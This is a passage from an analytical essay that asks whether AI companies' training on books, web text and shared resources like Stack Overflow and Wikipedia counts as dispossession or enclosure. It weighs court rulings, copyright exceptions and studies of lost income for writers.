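The companies have a serious defence, which is strongest for a developer that never pirated a book. People learn to write by reading, and nobody expects them to pay each time they remember a book or use its ideas and solutions in their own. Alsup thought requiring payment would be "unthinkable". Copyright leaves ideas, methods and grammar free for later writers to use, and these are most of what a model gains from a book. It gains them from millions of works, so any single author's contribution is tiny.

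Published text was also open to analysis long before language models. Dictionary makers combed books for examples, linguists counted words, and search engines copied the web to index it. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of library books without permission so that people could search them. Writers never had a custom of forbidding such work, so the companies can argue that training does not meet the prior holding condition, even on Marx's broad terms, which count custom as well as legal title.

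Anthropic told the court that negotiating with rightsholders would cost more than the licences were worth, so developers would stop seeking licences or stop building the technology. Judge Alsup found that the evidence could support either this prediction or the authors' view that a market for licences would grow. A rule requiring licences might also favour the richest developers and the largest publishers.

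In 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described content on the open web as "freeware". The industry's legal case rests instead on fair use, a defence for copying work that belongs to someone else.

The defence succeeds on one point, that writers never controlled who learned from their published work and so did not lose that control. They did have a kind of protection that nobody needed to write into law, because a human reader learns slowly and writes few books. A second Californian judge disagreed with Alsup mainly over whether the loss of that protection matters legally.

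### Market dilution and the case against Meta

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta had explored buying licences from publishers, then downloaded books from shadow libraries. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks such lawsuits, reports that Chhabria found the use highly transformative and granted Meta's motion because the authors had no evidence of market harm.

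Chhabria nonetheless thought that training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because of what lawyers call market dilution. He argued that a model trained on books can help users produce an endless number of new ones with very little time and effort. These books can compete for the same readers without copying a sentence from any author. If they take enough sales, fewer people will find it worthwhile to write, which is the outcome copyright exists to prevent. Chhabria expected the effect to vary by author. Agatha Christie's sales might survive, but an unknown successor might never find enough readers to keep writing.

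Alsup had compared the same complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. He said copyright does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce far more than any schoolchild. Chhabria's argument is better on this point, but it depends on evidence of lost sales, which the thirteen authors had hardly tried to supply.

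The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria considered the download together with the training it was for, rather than as a separate wrong that settled the matter, because fair use analysis decides whether copying was unlawful in the first place. Alsup's ruling therefore supports the dispossession claim on how companies got the books, and Chhabria's supports it on what happens to writers afterwards.

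Neither ruling has ended the litigation against Meta. The thirteen authors have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that he has scheduled the first trial over Meta's alleged book piracy for 3 May 2027, in a case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media.

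### A refused licence, and the cases still open

The clearest example of a company going around a refusal is Ross Intelligence, a small start-up that built an AI search engine for court opinions. Ross asked to license material from Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, which refused. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) recounts that Ross then obtained training data from a third party, LegalEase, in the form of legal questions and answers. The dispute concerned Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion, from which the data was derived.

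On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The court considered the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" because Ross had trained a competing research service, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross did not make a generative model, one that writes new text, and Alsup had distinguished the case on that ground in 2025, while the appeal was pending.

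Ross plainly acted outside market exchange, because Thomson Reuters had refused it a license. Yet it would be strange to call Thomson Reuters dispossessed. It is a large company, it kept its headnotes, and much of their substance came from judges' opinions, which belong to the public. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues, although the group speaks for authors, that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If the group is right, the ruling extended private ownership over a summary of public law, and the refusal to license looks more like enclosure than the copying does.

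The largest dispute is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined suits of authors and newspapers, including The New York Times, against OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, filed a brief opposing the companies' request to win without a trial. It argues that training is not transformative, that a substantial market for training licences already exists, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, takes the opposite side in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) and regards these cases as the most important opportunity so far to resolve the question. The journalist Lachlan Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of early November 2026, American courts had still not decided whether AI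 firms may train on copyrighted work.

A licensing market matters for dispossession as well as for copyright. When companies pay some publishers for the same kind of text that they copy from others without paying, it is harder to argue that licensing the rest was impossible.

### Europe's opt-out

The European Union regulates this mainly by statute. A 2019 directive allows text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of material. Research organisations and institutions such as libraries may copy works they can lawfully access for scientific research, and rights holders cannot object. Everyone else, including commercial developers, may also copy works for mining unless the rights holder has reserved the right, which should be done in machine-readable form for works online. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for detecting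 and respecting these reservations.

The exception applies only to works that the user can lawfully access, so it does little to help a company that trains on a shadow library. It does help companies that train on the open web, and rights holders can easily lose their right to refuse by not stating their refusal in machine-readable form. A German photographer sued LAION, an organisation that compiles data for training image models, over a picture on a photo agency's site. The site's written terms forbade automated copying. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg nonetheless ruled for LAION, partly because a sentence in ordinary language did not count as machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

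A Munich court limited the exception in November 2025. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT would reproduce in response to simple requests. The judges held that lyrics a model has memorised exist as copies in its weights. They reasoned that the exception covers copies made for analysis, but not a lasting copy inside the finished model. They held OpenAI liable for damages, though the judgment was open to appeal.

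In the same month, the English High Court decided the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because Stable Diffusion does not store the pictures. She largely found for Stability, apart from some limited trademark infringement, and later gave Getty permission to appeal. The ruling does not fully contradict the Munich one, since the German court had found recognisable lyrics in the model's output. But it shows that a national right to refuse achieves little if a company can train somewhere else. The preamble to the AI Act tries to close this gap by stating that developers who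 sell in Europe should respect European opt-outs wherever they train.

British law has an exception for non-commercial research but none for commercial training. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out rule like the European one as its preferred option. Musicians, writers and many members of the House of Lords opposed it, and in a March 2026 report the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

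### Whether the exceptions work like Enclosure Acts

An Enclosure Act changed the law so that a villager who grazed a cow on the old common became a trespasser. Someone who sees AI training as dispossession can argue that the European exception made a comparable change. A company once needed the holder's permission to copy a work, but it may now copy unless the holder objects. Enclosure commissioners also made people submit their claims, and those who did not know how, or who had the wrong kind of proof, could lose. The Hamburg photographer also lost, even though there was a written refusal on the page.

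Japan and Singapore fit the comparison better than Europe does. Japan changed its law in 2018 to allow copying for data analysis, with no opt-out, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright holder. Singapore's 2021 law also allows it and overrides contract terms that forbid it. Both legislatures removed most of the holder's power to refuse. None of these laws provides payment, whereas a commoner with a provable right normally got at least a plot of land.

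The comparison has a serious weakness, though. Enclosure took land that many people could use and gave one owner the power to keep the others out. A copyright exception does the reverse, because it limits the owner's power to exclude and lets researchers, libraries and rival companies use the work too. In this respect it resembles a right of common, which let a villager take firewood from someone else's land. Developers can keep the resulting models private, but under other laws, such as those on trade secrets and contracts, whereas the Enclosure Acts ended the old right and created the new private property in a single step.

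The politics differ too. Landowners in Parliament voted themselves land, whereas European legislators adopted the mining exception more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and many of them were thinking of researchers and data firms. Rightsholders are far better organised than commoners were. Few English villages could have stopped an enclosure, but rightsholders in Britain, with large publishers and famous musicians on their side, have so far stopped the change.

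Courts have also made companies pay for particular wrongs, which weakens any claim that the law simply serves the takers. Anthropic paid for keeping pirated books, Ross lost because it had built a rival product from Westlaw's material, and OpenAI lost in Munich over lyrics that its model could repeat. But no company in these cases had to pay for training a general-purpose model on text that it had obtained lawfully and did not reproduce. If other American courts follow Judge Alsup, a developer can buy a second-hand copy of a novel, scan it for training and owe the novelist nothing, even if the novelist objects.

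## What writers lose when their work is copied

The main objection to calling the collection of text dispossession is that writers can still use their work after it has been copied. A villager could no longer graze a cow on the common once a landowner fenced it, but a novelist whose book Anthropic downloaded in 2021 could still revise it, reprint it and sell the film rights. This objection would stand even if every court ruled the copying unlawful.

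### The objection from non-rivalry

Economists call a good non-rival when one person can use it without leaving less for others. Pasture is rival, because grass that one cow has eaten is gone for the rest. A text is non-rival, because any number of readers and training runs can use the same novel without wearing it out. Put together with the separation condition, this gives a short argument:

1. Dispossession requires that the people who held an asset lose it, or can no longer use it as they did.
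2. Copying a text leaves the text, and every use of it, with the writer.
3. Copying a text therefore does not dispossess the writer, however wrong it may be for other reasons.

The first premise comes from Marx, and dropping it would make the concept too broad, covering even a student who pirates a textbook. The second premise is less secure. English commoners mostly lost the use of land they had never owned. For a writer, having the file is only a small part of using a text. Writers also use their texts to earn money, find readers and win the next commission or job, and all of these depend on rival resources. A reader who spends ten dollars and a weekend on one novel cannot spend them on another. A writer's living can therefore be rival even when the text is not.

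Defenders of the dispossession claim can point to writers' loss of the power to refuse, the market for their work, their audience, and the conditions that make it worthwhile to write more. To answer the objection, they need evidence that these losses occurred and that copying caused them. Causation is much harder to show, because a capable model would still compete with a writer even if it had never seen that writer's work.

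### The power to refuse

Authors whose books a company pirated lost the chance to refuse. They lost it when the company downloaded the books, regardless of how AI affects the book trade. But the company violated their rights without taking those rights away. The authors still hold the copyright, can refuse other companies and can sue the one that pirated their books. Similarly, a farmer whose neighbour's sheep graze in his field without permission loses some grass, and perhaps the rent the neighbour should have paid, but keeps the field.

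The loss most directly due to the copying is the licence fee, the author's equivalent of the rent, and it is probably small for most authors. Anthropic paid $3,000 a book to settle a piracy claim, so that figure is a poor guide to what a licence would have cost. In an ordinary sale, no developer would pay more for a book than it would lose by leaving the book out, and one book among millions adds very little to a model.

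Two features make the loss worse than trespass. A neighbour can remove trespassing sheep, but developers cannot reliably remove a book from a finished model. Researchers are working on "unlearning", the removal of material or abilities from a trained model, but Noroozian and colleagues warn that it is not enough on its own to control what a model produces. The loss may also be general, because a right to refuse piracy does little to stop training if any company may train on a lawful copy. That is a loss only if authors could refuse training in the first place, which Judge Alsup denied and American courts have yet to settle.

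### Freelance writing since ChatGPT

The evidence about income is better, and the earliest comes from online marketplaces where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a paper on freelancers in Bangladesh, reports research by Demirci and colleagues on one of the leading platforms. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the writing and coding that AI can most easily do had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skill. A review, *AI and jobs* (2025), breaks this down by type of work, with falls of 30 per cent for writing, 21 per cent for software and web development, and 10 per cent for engineering.

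The same review reports much smaller losses for individual freelancers. Those who offered writing-related services got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned 5 per cent less. Both sets of figures may be right, because the first measures the work clients advertise and the second measures the work each freelancer wins. The review also describes a study that found the number of active writers and translators fell, which would leave more of the remaining work for those who stayed. The people who gave up would then have lost the most, but an average over those still working would leave them out.

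Experience does not seem to have protected freelancers. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers did no better than others, and may have done worse.

The newest figures come from OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, which both have a stake in the results. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall. In the following year, content writing's share of all posts fell from about 1.8 to 1.3 per cent. Content writing accounted for 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled. They suggest that clients now draft their own blog posts and product descriptions instead of commissioning them.

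The pattern across the platform is less consistent than this example suggests. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fitted the idea that freelancers do worse where people use ChatGPT most and better elsewhere. Chin and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim to measure substitution.

These studies give strong evidence that freelance writers have lost work to AI. But they compare kinds of work, not writers whose text developers used with writers whose text they left out. There is little reason to expect those two groups to differ, since a copywriter who had never put a word online would have lost the same clients. In this respect freelancers resemble the handloom weavers of the early nineteenth century, who lost their trade to the power loom, more than they resemble commoners. Marx treated the weavers' ruin as an effect of machinery under capitalist competition and did not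 count it as primitive accumulation.

A defender can answer that nobody needed the weavers' cloth to build a loom, whereas developers did need writers' text to build a model. This is true of writers as a group, but it is less clear that taking the text without permission caused their losses. If Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, as Alsup assumed, unlicensed copying made the competition cheaper and let it start sooner. The loss due to the copying is then the income writers would have earned in the meantime, which these studies do not measure.

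### Novels on Amazon

Books offer a closer test because most of the lawsuits concern them. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the harm that Judge Chhabria called market dilution. They took a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026 and ran the full text of each through software that detects AI writing. They then matched the results to daily sales up to June 2026, using data from one of the five largest publishers.

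Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20 per cent of the sample and earned 11 per cent of the revenue. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about a fifth by the spring of 2026. Most sold little, but some did very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 in a year, before Amazon took its share.

Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. The sample weakens this comparison because it contains only books published since January 2023, so its first quarter holds three months of new titles and every later quarter also holds the older ones. The number on sale would have grown many times over even without AI, and older books usually sell less than new ones.

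Their comparison of launches avoids this problem. It counts what each book earned from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. Revenue per book fell in six of eight genres between the books of 2023 and those of 2025. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven, and weak AI titles pulling down the average cannot explain that decline. The one genre where books with no detected AI text earned more, by 35 per cent, was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text had arrived last and was least common.

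This is the best evidence so far that AI has reduced what human novelists earn from a book. But, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge, the study compares genres and years, and genres differ in many ways. Revenue per book had also risen in 2024 before it fell. Because the study measures new releases, it suggests that writing another novel now pays less. It does not measure the value of the older books that developers copied, which are the assets authors held when the copying took place.

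### Models trained on one author

To connect a loss with training on a particular person's work, researchers need to vary the training. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had AI and 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Readers then chose the better of a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

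In one half of the experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. Readers with creative writing training preferred the human work by a factor of about six for style and eight for quality. The 516 college-educated general readers had no preference on style but preferred the AI passages on quality.

In the other half, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller body of text. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using purchased ebooks of that author's complete works. The experts now chose the AI passage about 74 per cent of the time for style and 58 per cent for quality. General readers chose it 80 per cent of the time for style and 70 per cent for quality. The passages did not repeat the authors' text to any significant extent. Fine-tuning a model and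 generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length.

In this comparison, training on one person's books made the difference. But the human competitors were imitating Rushdie or Atwood, so the study shows that a model can beat skilled imitators, not that readers would choose it over the author. The passages were short, the readers did not know that some were machine-written, and the models are now well out of date, so newer ones might do better even without fine-tuning. The general readers' preference for the models that were only prompted suggests that ordinary fiction can lose readers to AI not specially trained on it.

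The detector flagged 97 per cent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a later version for the 2026 Amazon study, but some of the novels they counted as free of AI text may still contain it.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

The fine-tuned models wrote new sentences in an author's style. Tvorun-Dunn's argument instead relied on the danger that models can only copy and so will sell authors' own texts back to the public. Plaintiffs in the copyright cases often claim something similar, while the companies tend to say that a model holds only statistical patterns. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights and found that both sides are wrong (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025).

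Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost completely. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it could produce a near-perfect copy of the rest. None of the models could reproduce even half of one per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Models probably memorise more of famous books because passages from them recur all over the web.

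Results for commercial chatbots also vary. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of a few books from a 2025 version of Claude, but 10 per cent or less of a book in most of their attempts across four companies' models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that three commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books after further training, but reproduced very little in normal use (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

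Memorisation therefore matters a good deal in deciding whether a model contains an unlawful copy, as the Munich court held about song lyrics, but much less in deciding whether authors have lost their living. Few people who want to read *1984* will try to extract it from a language model, and models have barely memorised the books of most authors who can least afford to lose income.

The other writing that models produce does not consist of copied pieces either. In a 2026 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each novel consisted of rare phrases, meaning strings of five or more words that appear in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. Such phrases made up 45 per cent of the text in the 50 highest-earning novels with substantial AI text, about 38 per cent in the 50 highest-earning novels with none, and 19 per cent in 200 novels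 that had won or been shortlisted for major prizes. The AI novels reused more, but the gap between the two human groups was much wider than the gap between AI and human bestsellers. If such reuse were copying, more than a third of the typical human bestseller would be copied too.

The claim that models only copy is false, which leaves the weaker premise that a model can do some of a writer's paid work without repeating the writer's sentences. The evidence on freelancing, self-published fiction and fine-tuned models supports this premise reasonably well. But relying on it weakens the dispossession argument, because a pirated edition takes sales by using the author's own words, while a new novel in the same genre takes them through competition, which writers have always faced and copyright allows.

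### The Relic condition

Deng and Liu's experiment with two scholars tries to show that something is taken from writers even when their words aren't copied. They used 68 books, chapters and papers (about 1,742 pages) by one scholar of cultural heritage and 35 pieces by another to write instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The instructions described how each scholar usually defines a subject, weighs evidence, ranks objections and rejects bad arguments. The two "scholar-bots" then commented on a doctoral proposal, reviewed a manuscript, wrote lectures and debated each other.

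Three senior academics produced 18 reports on the individual tasks. Every report on peer review and doctoral supervision judged the work to be up to standard. The lectures drew more reservations, mostly because they had no planned time for questions. The academics' views on what post each bot's work would merit ranged from Senior Lecturer to Professor for one bot and from Senior Lecturer to Associate Professor for the other. The strictest assessor stopped at Senior Lecturer because the bots had no publications, grants or completed doctoral students.

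Ten research students also tried the bots and gave them average marks of 6.4 to 6.8 out of 7 on five qualities, including theoretical depth and reliability. These marks add little because the students all knew the researcher personally and worked in related fields. Nearly every answer was also at the top of the scale, so the survey could hardly have revealed a difference in quality. The expert judgments are more informative, but the bots assessed the research team's own proposal and manuscript, and the reports did not follow one format.

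Deng and Liu argue that scholars have to publish to have a career, that publishing makes their reasoning easy to extract, and that a university needs only a good-enough replacement for them. They call this predicament the Relic condition, after a science fiction device that stores a person's mind and the older sense of a relic as what remains after destruction. They describe the resulting dispossession as "structurally invisible" because the articles stay in circulation.

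People can miss a loss because the original is still there, which answers part of the objection from non-rivalry. A scholar could keep every article and still lose the supervision, reviewing and teaching that the articles used to bring in. But the articles would look the same if nobody had taken anything, so someone who claims a hidden loss has to point to a change elsewhere, such as fewer posts or lower pay. Deng and Liu's experiment shows no such change, since they have kept the bots out of use.

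Deng and Liu's result also fits awkwardly with a complaint about training. They only gave written instructions to an existing model, so anyone with access to the publications could do the same. An opt-out from training would not have protected either scholar, and a law against scraping would have made little difference. The result suggests that very capable models and public scholarship together threaten scholars.

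### Readers, and reasons to write

Writers can also lose an audience, and with it a reason to write. Stack Overflow, where programmers ask questions and volunteers answer them, is an extreme case. Users posted 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. In September 2026 they posted 969, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The count excludes deleted questions, and questions from older months have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

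The site was already declining before ChatGPT, having lost about half its questions over more than eight years, but it then lost 99 per cent of the remainder in less than four. Noroozian and colleagues cite a study in which activity fell by 25 per cent in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available.

Stack Overflow is also the case in which a community's own writing most plausibly contributed to its decline. Early language models learned much of their programming skill from Stack Overflow and its sister sites. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed over two million questions from 2020 to 2025. The topics with the most questions before ChatGPT, where volunteers had already written the most, lost share afterwards, and within them the easy questions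 fell most. Among questions about Python, basic ones fell from 33 to about 7 per cent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The evidence is indirect, because popular topics also have more manuals and tutorials elsewhere on the web that a model could learn from.

Han and colleagues conclude that harder knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a collapsing total. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from roughly 16,000 a month to a little over 2,000.

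Experienced contributors seem to be leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors over 17 months, in which those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. They were unpaid, but they had readers and standing among their peers, and they have little reason to write answers that no one will read. The company disputes the gloomier conclusions, and its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that people now reach knowledge differently but that it has not disappeared. That is true of the existing archive, which anyone can still read, but it does not explain who will write new answers.

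Other communities have fared better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting. In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5 per cent relative to the others, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. AI-detection software gave no sign that machine-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones.

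They also reran the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of communities had been drifting apart for years. The same problem could affect any study that compares one website with another, though drift of that size could not account for Stack Overflow's decline. The results also suggest that people go to Reddit for something a chatbot does not supply, perhaps the experience of someone who has had the same trouble with a landlord.

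There is no sign yet that people are writing fewer books. Self-published titles registered in the United States rose by 39 per cent in 2025 to over 3.5 million, according to figures cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Many of these titles contain AI text, and of 385 authors who kept using AI after their first book containing it, 287 published more often than before. If training on books has weakened the reasons to write, it has done so for writers who depend on the income from each book, and a count of titles does not separate them from other writers.

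### A novelist and a commoner

Suppose a writer publishes a crime novel on Amazon every year and earns $9,000 from each. A developer copies her first five books from a shadow library and trains a model on them. Three years later, her eighth book earns $6,000, partly because hundreds of cheaply produced crime novels now compete for the same readers. She still has all eight books and their copyrights.

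If the developer had left out only her five books, the model would be almost exactly as good, the competing stories would still appear, and she would still earn about $6,000. Copying her work therefore cost her a licence fee at most. If the developer had left out every book whose author had not agreed, the model might have been worse, later or more expensive, and she might have gone on earning $9,000 for some time. Any loss beyond that fee therefore comes from the copying of many authors' books together.

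In a third version, someone fine-tunes a model on her five books and sells new stories in her style about a detective very like hers. Readers who used to wait for her next book buy these instead. The stories would not exist without her books, so her loss follows directly from the use of her text. The fine-tuning study suggests that this would be cheap.

A commoner who keeps one cow on the village pasture gets milk and perhaps a calf to sell. When a landowner encloses the pasture, the cow has nowhere to graze, and the commoner has to sell it. The loss is immediate and nearly total, and it does not depend on what customers later choose.

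The novelist in the first version has lost some of the use of her work, since she cannot sell books as profitably as before. That loss partly fits the wording of the separation condition, but the copying of her own books did not cause it. She is much like a weaver facing a power loom. The third version comes closest to enclosure because her own work is what displaces her, but she can still keep writing and selling, and readers may still prefer the original.

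### Dependence

Enclosure also made commoners depend on wages. Writers rarely go through that change, because they already depended on the market before AI models arrived. Novelists lived by selling their work and freelancers by finding clients. Losing part of that income is a real hardship and may force them into other work, but most writers do not meet the sixth condition.

A newer kind of dependence, on AI tools, is easier to find. Freelancers have taken up these tools quickly, including those whose trade the tools are undercutting. The Bangladesh paper cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent and improved the results. Freelancers who refuse to use it must compete with people who work much faster. According to *From Producing to Validating*, such workers now learn new skills to stay employable in the short term, whereas they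 once did so to build a career. They have to get their tools from companies whose models were trained on work like theirs. Still, unlike villagers, who had only one common, freelancers can choose among several competing companies, some of which offer free versions, and anyone with a suitable computer can run a model whose weights are public.

Programmers who used Stack Overflow are closer to the commoners' position, because they got most of the answers they needed from one another, in public and without payment. Many now take their problems to a company's model instead. The old answers remain, but programming languages and libraries change every year, and few new answers cover the new versions. When a programmer solves a problem with a chatbot, the solution usually stays in a private conversation that other programmers cannot read, though the company may be able to learn from it.

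## Whether a commons has been enclosed

Stack Overflow, with its volunteers and shared rules, was close to a commons. The books in the lawsuits were already private property, so a company that downloads a novel from LibGen bypasses existing property rights rather than enclosing a commons.

The comparison with enclosure should therefore work best for text that people held in common. It also depends on the fourth condition, exclusive control. Copying Wikipedia stops nobody from reading it, so any exclusive control must come from something other than the copying.

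### Copyright as an earlier fence

Legal scholars wrote about the enclosure of ideas long before language models, usually meaning the growth of copyright and patents. Boyle (2002), in *Fencing off ideas*, described a "commons of the mind" that patents and copyright were closing off. In 1918 the American judge Louis Brandeis took it for granted that ideas, once published, were "free as the air to common use". Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, argued that legislators and courts were abandoning that rule by allowing patents on gene sequences and business methods, lengthening copyright terms and, in Europe, giving database owners rights over collections of facts. *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (Boyle, 2003) gave the process the name that later writers have used.

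Boyle discusses the case of Moore, a patient whose doctors developed a valuable cell line from his spleen and patented it. The Supreme Court of California decided that Moore had no property rights in the cell line because they would make it harder for scientists to share material, yet it spoke approvingly of the doctors' patent. Judge Alsup's ruling on Anthropic leaves a novelist in a similar position, since she cannot charge for the training but the company can charge for the model.

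Boyle gives less support to writers who want a new right to refuse training. He put the burden of proof on anyone asking for more intellectual property, including owners who said that cheaper copying called for stricter control. He replied that the internet made piracy easier but also made publishing cheaper and markets larger, so owners might well gain overall. Writers can answer that language models cut the cost of writing a competing book, which the internet did not, and the Amazon figures give that answer some support. Still, a right to control who learns from a published text would close off some of what Boyle wanted to keep open, and large publishers would hold many of those rights.

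Harvey sides with Boyle. His 2004 essay lists the TRIPS agreement, which sets intellectual property rules for members of the World Trade Organization, among the new mechanisms of dispossession. Companies can patent seeds and genetic material and then use the patents against the populations whose farming helped to develop them. But Harvey also lists turning culture into commodities, and calls the music industry notorious for exploiting "grassroots culture and creativity". He objects both to taking from a shared culture and to enclosing it, and in the seed example the same companies do both.

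Scraping matches the taking in that example. To match the rest, an AI company would need something like the patent, a power to exclude the people the text came from.

### Three commons and their rules

Text that is free to read is not necessarily a commons. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) follows the political scientist Elinor Ostrom in separating open access, where no rule limits what anyone takes, from a commons, which a defined community runs under rules its members can change. Most of the web is nearer to open access. People who post recipes and opinions do not govern the web together, so a company that scrapes their pages may wrong each of them without enclosing a commons.

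Garrido-Merchán also explains why a store of knowledge needs governing even though nobody can use it up. Hosting it, checking it and defending its licence take money and time, which can run out.

Wikipedia fits this description well. Volunteers write the articles and enforce the rules, and the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers. Free software projects such as Linux fit it too. The scientific literature is a more doubtful case because, although researchers produce it together and review one another's work, publishers own many of the articles and charge people to read them.

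Wikipedia and much free software rely on share-alike licences. Anyone may copy and change the material, for profit or not, but must release any altered version they distribute on the same terms. Linux uses the best known of these licences, the GNU General Public License. Williams admires share-alike licensing because it uses copyright to stop people from making shared code private. A company that trains a model on such code and then keeps the model to itself seems to be doing what the licence was written to prevent.

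The licence on a shared work may not bind a company that trains a model on it. A company needs a licence only for copying that the law would otherwise forbid, so if training is fair use, the company can ignore the licence's conditions. In 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. By mid-2024 a federal judge had dismissed most of their claims, though not the claim that the companies had broken the terms of the licences.

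The Wikimedia Foundation supports AI training as fair use but argues that a chatbot must obey the licence, including by giving credit, when it fetches a page to answer a question. It takes this position in a brief submitted to Judge Stein in the New York cases against OpenAI (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). Stein has not yet accepted the brief. The Foundation's guiding principles already support third parties who copy its content within the licence, "regardless of motivation or purpose".

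The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, does not regard training as an unlawful taking, and this complicates the claim that training encloses Wikipedia. But the Foundation does not speak for every volunteer, and Williams is certain that vast numbers of contributors would consider a ruling that training is fair use unjust.

### Williams's case for a new enclosure

Williams, of the Harvard and Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, starts from a theory that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler published in 2002 to explain how scattered volunteers had produced Linux. Benkler argued that when a job needs many small contributions from people who know different things, volunteers who choose their own tasks can do it more efficiently than a firm or a market, provided that somebody checks each contribution and accepts or rejects it. Programmers do this by reviewing proposed changes to code, and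 scientists do it through peer review. A commons also has to defend itself against "defectors", who take its wealth for private gain, and "incompetents", whose contributions do more harm than good.

Williams thinks AI produces both on a scale nobody has seen before. The companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while the people who wrote the text can expect a few billion, most of it from the Anthropic settlement. Williams cites an estimate by Kandpal and Raffel that training text would be the largest cost of a major model if developers had to pay for it, and concludes that what happens inside the companies is "incidental" by comparison.

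That conclusion goes too far. As Williams points out, the companies draw on much the same public text, yet some build far better models than others, so much of the value must come from engineering and computing power. The estimate measures how much labour went into the text, not how much the text adds to the price of a model.

Williams concedes that training leaves the existing commons in place, so Williams bases the comparison on the private gain and the damage to the communities that maintain the commons. Williams thinks Boyle's parallel between enclosure and the growth of copyright is only partial, because the growth of copyright never did that kind of damage and may even have helped some creators. English landowners already had the power to take the commons, and capitalism gave them a motive. Companies have long had a motive to take from culture, but until now they could do so only on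 a small scale, such as by making a Sherlock Holmes film.
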